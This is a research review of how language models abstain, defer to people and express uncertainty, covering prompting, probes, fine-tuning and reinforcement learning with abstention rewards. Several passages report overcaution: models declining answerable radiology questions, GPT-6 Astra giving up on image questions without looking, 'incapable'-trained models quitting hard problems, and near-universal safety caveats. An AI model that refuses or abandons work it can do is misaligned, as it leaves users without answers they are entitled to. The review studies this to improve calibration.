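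They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the problem has a solution. By the end of the working, its accuracy was above 80% for most of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of editing, since the unsolvable problems were altered versions of ordinary ones.

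The most useful experiment combined the probe with a prompt. Whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, the system ended the model's reasoning and inserted a strict instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if any step relied on missing information. On a test set of 568 problems, half of them solvable, abstention on the unsolvable ones rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on the solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and rose slightly for Qwen3-8B.

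Much of this depended on when the instruction was given. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, abstention reached 74% when the probe triggered the instruction, but only 42% when the model's own "I don't know" at an interruption triggered it. Accuracy on solvable problems was about the same. A prompt can therefore make a model act on information it has but would otherwise not use. But in this experiment a trained classifier determined when to give the instruction, and permission to abstain at the start of the prompt had not been enough.

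### More willing, or better at choosing?

A deferral prompt improves a model's choices about when to answer only if it raises abstention mainly on unanswerable questions, so tests should measure abstention separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) measured both for 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to copy the answer to a doctor's question from a patient's report or mark the question unanswerable. Of the 614 questions, 154 had no answer in the report. The prompt included two worked examples with answers, and Sinha and McDonald added a third in which the right response was to decline.

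Twelve of the 13 models then declined more of the answerable questions. Together they withdrew 272 answers, about three quarters of which had been good, scoring at least 0.5 for word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, mostly because of one model. The example removed some false answers, but it didn't selectively remove weak answers to the answerable questions.

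*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on questions about dates and times. Adding examples of unanswerable questions to the prompt increased both correct and mistaken abstentions.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* offers a possible explanation. It found that altering a model's internal activity to push it towards abstention for one reason, such as ambiguity, also changed how often it abstained for lack of knowledge or for safety. If prompts act similarly, a warning about unclear questions could increase refusals of clear ones.

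In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to limit such spillover by pushing harder when the features linked to abstention were already active. In LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a small model that takes images, this improved the balance between answering and abstaining when the image didn't fit the question. The benefit was smaller when the right answer was missing from the options.

Current frontier models also have trouble when the correct answer is missing from the options, at least in an obscure subject. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic and tested eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". In one version the correct answer was among the other options, and in a second version another wrong answer replaced it.

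When the correct answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of these questions and the Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, 11 points each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones.

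The same permission thus produced very different levels of caution, and most of the models barely reacted to the change that should have mattered. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 54%, counting both correct answers and correct abstentions. A program that always abstained would have scored 50%.

A model that hasn't learned a particular Arctic finding can't detect that the finding is missing from the options, and no prompt wording can supply it. Abstaining is then reasonable even if the test marks it as a mistake, so these results don't show that the models are generally bad at choosing. Every model could work out the answer to the sums, which is why a warning could have such a large effect there.

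*EarthRecord* (2026) shows that some recent models can separate the two kinds of question well. It tests models on questions about land use, which they answer using satellite images and software tools. Twelve of the questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model tried each of them three times. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 35 of these 36 attempts, but in only 4.6% of attempts at questions that required it to recognise something on the ground. Claude Opus 5.5 had similar results, abstaining in 35 of 36 and 4.2% respectively.

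GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts, but it also abstained in 38.8% of the recognition attempts, usually after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of these correctly every time. An instruction to look at the image before declining might lead Astra to answer some of these questions correctly, and would test whether it declines because it can't answer or because it doesn't try hard enough.

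Methods other than prompting, such as further training, can reduce both false answers and false abstentions. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Three open models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 29% to 51% of the unanswerable questions, while the frontier models answered 9% to 11%. Further training of the open models reduced both kinds of mistake, though the improvement was on one familiar type of question.

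Sinha and McDonald got a better result from checking other models than from their example. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered. When the prompt contained no examples, the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered fell by 4 percentage points, with no detectable change in the overall score. This method requires running many models on each question.

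### Handing the question to a person

Developers often want a model to hand uncertain cases to a person, which assumes that someone is available and likely to do better. Suppose an error costs £100 and a person's time costs £5 per case. Handing over saves money on average if the person is more than five percentage points more likely than the model to be right. If the person is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the model should hand over whenever its own chance of being right is below 90%. With a new employee who is right 80% of the time, the cut-off falls to 75%.

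The instruction "pass difficult cases to a colleague" doesn't include who is on duty or how long the queue is, and the model usually can't tell. If nobody will read the question until morning, the handover is in effect a refusal. Too many handovers also lengthen the queue for the cases that need a person most, and may leave staff with less time for each.

Few studies measure these drawbacks directly, but the radiology test gives an idea of the extra work. When the model declines a question, the doctor has to go back to the full report. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 declined about 155 of the 614 questions, and the report contained the answer to about 26 of them. Ministral 3 14B declined about 219, of which 93 had answers. Opus also gave about 25 answers that the report didn't support, so declining more often could still be worthwhile if each false answer does enough harm. Sinha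 and McDonald did not measure the doctors' time or harm to patients.

People were more reliable than the models at this task. On questions that two annotators answered, the annotators' answers overlapped with each other by 0.94 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the models' answers overlapped with the annotators' by 0.76 on average. A doctor who has the report open is therefore a good person for the model to defer to.

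That may not hold for whoever answers a support line. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people recruited through social media 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The participants answered an average of 26.5 ordinary questions correctly, but 14 of them caught none of the three faulty ones. The paper's claim that over 80% struggled can't be right, because even with those 14, participants caught an average of 2.02 faulty questions, which means at least 29 people caught all three. Still, more than a quarter of the group made the same mistake as the models. If the model passes on only the question and its options, the person may choose a wrong option too, so the handover should include what the model found wrong with the question.

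## Do required uncertainty statements tell the reader anything?

Handing a question to a person takes up that person's time, and declining it leaves the user without an answer. A model can avoid both problems by answering every question and stating how sure it is, so that readers can decide which answers to check. Developers can ask for these statements in the prompt or train a model to write them, but they help only if they separate the answers that are likely to be wrong from the rest.

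### What makes a statement informative

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The model could hedge in words, as in "probably 1931", or give a percentage, as in "1931 (60% sure)". The company could also print a fixed disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", under every reply.

The disclaimer is true, and it may remind a new user to be careful. But the same disclaimer appears under right and wrong dates, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A hedge or a percentage is just as uninformative if the model attaches the same one to every answer. To be useful, the statement has to vary with the chance of error.

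Researchers often use a score called AUROC to measure how well expressed doubt separates wrong answers from right ones. If each wrong answer is paired with each right answer, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer expresses more doubt, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Adding the same disclaimer to every answer makes every pair a tie, so it scores exactly 0.5.

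AUROC measures only how well a model's stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one scores a perfect 1, yet most readers would trust both. So percentages also need to be calibrated, and readers need to understand a word such as "probably" roughly as the model uses it.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how informative hedges are when models add them unprompted. They tested five open models (gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B) on 142 factual questions. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without naming the person or thing it was about, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

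The models gave no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 11.1% of their right answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was somewhat informative. But the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, because in about 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both had a hedge or neither did.

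The published rates imply 1,169 answers, of which 518 were wrong and 200 had a hedge. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would find 128 errors and miss the other 390. A reader who checked 200 answers at random would find about 89 errors.

Removing the subject of a question should have made the models less sure. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for full questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

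The exact figures depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" but not "likely" or "generally". Their two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and scored the hedges again. The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats. It didn't ask for expressions of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether required statements are any better than the hedges models use by default.

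### Hedges on request

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, did test requests. They gave 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, questions from ten datasets, with and without an instruction to express uncertainty. They measured faithfulness, which compares how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. For consistency, they had the model answer 20 more times and checked how many of these replies supported the original claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

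faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

where the average covers all the claims in the answer. If a model sounds 90% sure of a claim that only 40% of its other replies support, the claim scores 0.5.

The overall score is the average of the mean scores in ten bands of consistency, which gives each level of consistency equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its score in each band equals its consistency there and the bands run evenly from 0 to 1.

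The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without the instruction, because they sounded almost certain even when their answers varied widely. With it, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. The second range is somewhat inflated, since it uses the best prompt for each model and dataset.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2 13B, a small open model, to name film directors and express any uncertainty. Two of its replies suggest why such requests help so little. It correctly named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, but added that he might have shared the credit. For *Two of Us*, it named John Henderson, citing IMDb, and added that it couldn't be absolutely certain. Without the instruction to express uncertainty, it had named Bruce Beresford. The model followed the instruction both times, but its caveats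 barely distinguished a correct answer from a guess.

### How Faithful Uncertainty Tuning works

Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method for training a model to hedge better. It builds its training examples from the model's own replies and doesn't need an answer key.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, drawing each reply at random according to the model's own probabilities.
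2. Compare each reply with the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is the model's confidence in that reply.
3. Choose the matching phrase from a list of nine, which runs from "impossible" (10% or less) through "possible" (40% to 55%) to "certain" (over 90%). The ranges are based on research into how people understand such words.
4. Add the phrase to the reply, either by having another model rewrite the sentence or by putting a stock sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
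5. Train the model further on all the hedged replies, a step known as fine-tuning.

Suppose seven of the ten replies name Allen as a film's director, two name Baker and one names Cole. Each reply naming Allen agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so it gets the phrase "likely". Each reply naming Baker agrees with one of the other nine and gets "almost impossible", and the reply naming Cole agrees with none and gets "impossible". All ten go into the training data, so the model should keep its original mix of answers and learn only which phrase to attach to each. After training, it writes a hedged answer directly, without generating ten replies first.

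Eikema and colleagues trained three small open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions. On other PopQA questions, training with rewritten sentences raised OLMo2 13B's faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78, and training with stock endings raised it to 0.73. Simply asking the model to hedge gave 0.58. With rewritten sentences, OLMo2 7B reached 0.79 and Tülu 3 8B reached 0.71. OLMo2 13B did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

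The trained hedges can be odd to read. OLMo2 13B attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its PopQA answers. Low confidence was appropriate, since only about 22% of the answers were correct. The model was still slightly overconfident overall, with an average stated confidence of about 29%, taking the middle of each phrase's range. But a sentence such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" reads as a denial, when the answer was only a guess. "This is a guess" would be more accurate, because a model with no information about a film has no basis for ruling anyone out. A different list of phrases gave a similar score, 0.80, so developers can probably choose clearer ones.

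They also trained a version that states its confidence as a number instead of a phrase. It scored slightly higher on PopQA, at 0.81, but never gave a number above 80%, so it understated the model's confidence in its most consistent answers.

### Prompting and reinforcement learning as alternatives

MetaFaith aims for the same result without training. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system prompt that describes the assistant as very good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of phrases that express doubt. Compared with a plain request, these prompts raised faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.53 to about 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.60 to about 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

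Across the four models in this test, the sample phrases alone accounted for between half and four-fifths of the improvement. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B both still reached nearly 0.69 when the prompt included the phrases but left out the description of self-knowledge.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, changed the training reward instead. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence. It produces several replies to each question, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. The reward is mainly for confidence scores that match the model's consistency, but it also covers correctness and calibration. (Developers can also train the number with a scoring rule based only on whether the answer is right.)

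The metacognitive part is a further prediction. The model estimates how well its confidence scores match its consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the match is better than the group's average, training multiplies the reply's advantage on faithfulness by

1 + (1 − (predicted match − actual match)²)

This factor ranges from 1 to 2, so a reply with a perfect self-estimate gets twice the weight of one with the worst possible estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then converts the numbers into hedges that fit the text.

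They trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. The table shows average faithfulness and accuracy across the ten datasets, with faithfulness measured on a revised version of the earlier scale.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
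| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Metacognitive feedback gave the best faithfulness in both models, and turning the numbers into words reduced it very little. The trained models outscored much larger ones that used MetaFaith prompts, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). But the larger models answered far more questions correctly, 78% and 69%, so many users would still be better served by them.

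The benefit of the extra feedback is less certain than it appears in the table. The feedback made a large difference for Qwen but a modest one for Llama, and ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than no training for Qwen. Llama's starting score is also doubtful. The ten dataset scores behind it are identical to those in the 2025 MetaFaith paper, which used the older scale and the best prompt for each dataset, so the team may not have recalculated them. This affects how much Llama appears to have improved, but not how the trained versions compare with one another.

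Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, a much larger drop than Eikema and colleagues found for their own models. They tested only short factual questions like those used in training, but these ten datasets also include problems that need longer answers. Fine-tuning on one-sentence replies may have made Qwen worse at those problems.

### A model can be consistently wrong

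All three methods match the wording to how consistently the model answers, not to whether the answer is correct. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten attempts, the faithful statement is "It is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia." Eikema and colleagues warn about this. Their method can convey only the uncertainty the model already has.

Consistency between answers is still a useful clue to whether they are correct. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models became more reliable when they withheld answers that changed between two attempts. But the models had given the remaining wrong answers both times, so a hedge based on agreement between attempts would not have flagged any of them.

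The 2026 results show how weak the clue can be. Liu and colleagues report a Brier score for each model, which here is the average squared difference between the model's consistency and the correctness of its answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A perfect score is 0, and always assuming a 50% chance would score 0.25. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 and the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.31, so a reader who took their consistency as the probability of being right would have done worse than one who always assumed 50%. A hedge that matched their consistency exactly would have given the reader the same error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.15 and GPT-5 scored 0.19, partly because they are right more often.

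Making a model more faithful can make its stated confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right. Llama's faithfulness was 0.84 with metacognitive feedback, compared with 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.26 compared with 0.20. MetaFaith reports a similar conflict. When a plain request for hedges was combined with Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

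These faithfulness scores therefore can't be compared with the AUROC of 0.56 for unprompted hedges. A model could score 0.8 for faithfulness and still hedge its right and wrong answers almost equally often. A developer who wants hedges to flag errors has to test them on questions with known answers.

### Wording that doesn't follow the risk

A model can also choose the wrong words when it has the right numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts to describe. Each forecast was a set of 100 estimates of an event's probability. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The researchers placed the same forecasts in six settings, including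 floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations.

The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same prompt again. But their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing how certain a forecast was. A model might, for example, describe one event as "likely" and a more probable one as "unlikely". Changing only the setting could affect the results. Giving the models exact summary figures reduced this effect but didn't correct the order. The scoring penalised models for leaving some phrases unused, so a low score doesn't always mean the phrases were out of order.

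Stating a percentage avoids this problem if the number is sound, although readers often misunderstand percentages too.

Warnings can also become so common that they no longer distinguish one answer from another. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless safety-related questions, such as why people shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia. When the user gave no identity, 90.8% of the answers contained a safety caveat. The rate was 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician, 89.6% for a pharmacology researcher and 99.2% for a patient with a new prescription.

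These caveats warn about danger rather than possible errors in the answer, and many were probably appropriate, since all the questions touched on safety. The experiment had no comparison group of questions that involve no danger, so it can't show that the models attach caveats indiscriminately. But a reader with 50 such answers would learn very little from a caveat on any one of them.

### Training a model to doubt itself

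Training a model to express doubt may change more than its wording. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give some reason for concern in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, although they did not train models to state uncertainty about answers. They trained on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as an ordinary person might describe them to a counsellor. GPT-4o wrote a version of each reaction for each of six beliefs about oneself, including being incapable and being capable. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on the reactions for each belief.

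They tested how this affected unrelated tasks in three small open models. They measured the probability each model gave to fixed replies, rather than having the models write their own. The table shows how many percentage points higher that probability was in the "incapable" version than in the "capable" one.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B (three runs) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" | 7 to 9 | 16 | 12 |
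| Giving up on hard problems | 9 to 13 | 21 | 10 |
| Stopping after being told an answer was wrong | 12 to 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Changing an answer after pushback | 11 to 47 | 0 | 0 |

"I don't know" and giving up rose together in all three models, but only Llama changed its answers more often under pressure.

The "incapable" versions of the models abstained more often even though they knew about as much as the "capable" ones. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, the two versions of each model answered almost the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both got right, the "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" a probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the "capable" ones. The phrase appeared in only four of the training reactions for the "incapable" belief, so the models weren't simply repeating it.

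Because the table compares two opposite beliefs, it doesn't show how far either version moved from the original model. Giving up also rose by a similar amount when the reactions expressed worthlessness, so a generally negative tone may be enough to cause the increase.

Wu and colleagues got some of the same effects without training, by stating the belief in one sentence of the prompt. Across four models, the "incapable" version was 21 to 34 points more likely to give up on hard problems, but only 2 to 9 points more likely to answer "I don't know".

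All of this text described the speaker rather than a particular answer. The experiments didn't test statements about a single answer, such as "I'm not sure of this date", which may have no such effect. But a developer who adds "you often make mistakes" to a system prompt to encourage caution should check whether the model also stops trying on hard problems.

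## What does rewarding "I don't know" teach a model?

Wu and colleagues trained models on expressions of self-doubt, which had the side effect of making them abstain more often. Developers can also train a model to abstain directly, either by using examples of when to admit doubt or by letting it attempt questions and giving abstentions their own score.

### Learning from examples of doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first had the model answer every question in a training set. Each question was then paired with its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Further training on these texts taught the model to give an answer and then say whether it was sure.

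The R-Tuning paper tested three early open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, using average precision, a score that is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects that appeared in the training set, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, but by less than one point in five of them. On subjects left out of training, the results varied much more, and ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of six comparisons. On one set of factual questions, R-Tuning scored 13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with LLaMA-13B but more than 3 points lower with LLaMA-7B. R-Tuning also did better on a sixth dataset after training on five others together. The paper concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, but the mixed results on new subjects only partly support this.

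Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tried a blunter version of R-Tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if every reply was wrong, made "I don't know" the target answer. After this training on CRAG, a set of factual questions, a model that had solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K solved only 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Some of the abstentions may have been justified, because the training seems to have damaged the model's mathematics as well as making it cautious. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same factual questions also cut GSM8K accuracy, to 16.3%.

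The effect of training also depends on the starting model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on AbstentionBench. R-Tuning had the best abstention scores on two of the datasets with Qwen3-8B, but it was the weakest method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Changing a small share of the training examples can be enough to make a model abstain more often. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 2.5% of the replies in a training set with abstentions, choosing the examples they estimated to have the most influence on abstention. Four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters then abstained on more unanswerable questions. The paper's main measure covered only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't count false refusals, where a model declines to answer an answerable question.

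Labels such as "I am unsure" also go out of date. They record what the model didn't know when the developer tested it, and training then changes the model.

### The three-way reward

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the replies that the model currently writes. A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average reward for answering is

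q − (1 − q)L = q(1 + L) − L

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If a model has probability q of being right, answering raises its expected score only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), the abstention threshold. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model that answers ten questions with q = 0.6 and gets six right gains 6 points and loses 12, an average of −0.6 per question, so it would have done better to abstain. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so their threshold is 0. A developer who wants a threshold of t sets L to t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9 points.

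TruthRL sets L to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. The model doesn't receive q during training. Training again favours replies that score above their group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.25 and abstentions become less likely. If abstentions scored −1 like wrong answers, training on a group with no right answers would not favour abstaining over answering wrongly.

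### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows averages across the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 40% | 49% | 11% | 45% |
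| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 52% | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| Three-way reward | 44% | 19% | 37% | 70% |

Training with the three-way reward cut the original model's errors by almost two thirds and also increased its right answers. Compared with the same training without separate credit for abstaining, it produced 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones per hundred questions.

The results were less favourable without documents, when the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Llama's right answers fell from 32% to 31%, while its errors fell from 53% to 21%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell from 23% to 19%, and it abstained on more than two thirds of the questions. TruthRL carried over to mathematics much better than R-Tuning did, solving 84.6% of the GSM8K problems and abstaining on 2.7%.

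Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 works best. They scored each model by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0, just as the 0 reward does. On CRAG, the model trained with 0 scored 37.2 and the one trained with +0.5 scored 34.7. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the scores become 49.2 and 51.6, so the model trained with +0.5 is better.

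The gain in selective accuracy could come from recognising likely errors or from answering better. To separate the two, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares TruthRL with a rule applied to the outputs of the same model without TruthRL training. The rule withheld answers when repeated samples disagreed in meaning, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted it to match TruthRL's coverage. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions.

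On average, the untrained model would have been wrong on 84.6% of the questions where the rule withheld an answer and 84.3% of those TruthRL declined to answer, so TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain. It made fewer errors because training had improved its answers.

Their own method trains the model only to answer correctly, then uses a probe of its internal activity to withhold doubtful answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, while TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two models. The main reason to separate answering from withholding is therefore that the operator can adjust the cut-off later.

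TruthRL offers little of that control, even with retraining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with these rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

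### How far the abstention reward can shift a model

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. It used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

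| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than a random guess. Both models stopped abstaining, as the formula predicts. As the reward rose, Granite suddenly switched to abstaining on every question, while Qwen changed more gradually.

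Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their Qwen results support this less when the baseline is the untrained model, which could already abstain. Compared with that model, a reward of 0 led to the same number of errors and about ten fewer right answers per hundred questions. A reward of +0.3 led to 17 fewer errors and 17 fewer right answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

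The method failed in a different way on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems without answer options. The untrained Granite model wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. With a reward of −0.25, the model finished training with 66% of its replies right, 34% wrong and no abstentions.

Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning by replacing a random 30% of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Compared with the model that never abstained, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems but also 31 fewer right ones. It was also right less often when it did answer, at 57%. Replacing the answers to questions that Granite had got wrong, instead of a random 30%, worked no better.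 That model got 21% right and 34% wrong, perhaps because it was already abstaining in about 60% of its replies before reinforcement learning.

### What rewarding only correct answers takes away

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers but not abstentions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects refusals of unanswerable questions by training four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Although every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards.

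They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The model being trained earned 1 point for refusing to answer an unanswerable problem or correctly solving a solvable one, and 0 for any other reply. The table compares models trained only on solvable problems with models trained on the mixture.

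| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

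The mixture restored refusal in the three larger models and raised it well above the original level in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The smallest model refused most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mixture. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023, a test of only 40 competition problems. With 50% unanswerable problems, average accuracy on answerable problems fell more, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

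Shi and colleagues argue that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because refusal carried over from mathematics to factual questions. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, and the models were tested on answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse most factual questions would have scored just as high. Ruling this out would require a matching set of answerable factual questions.

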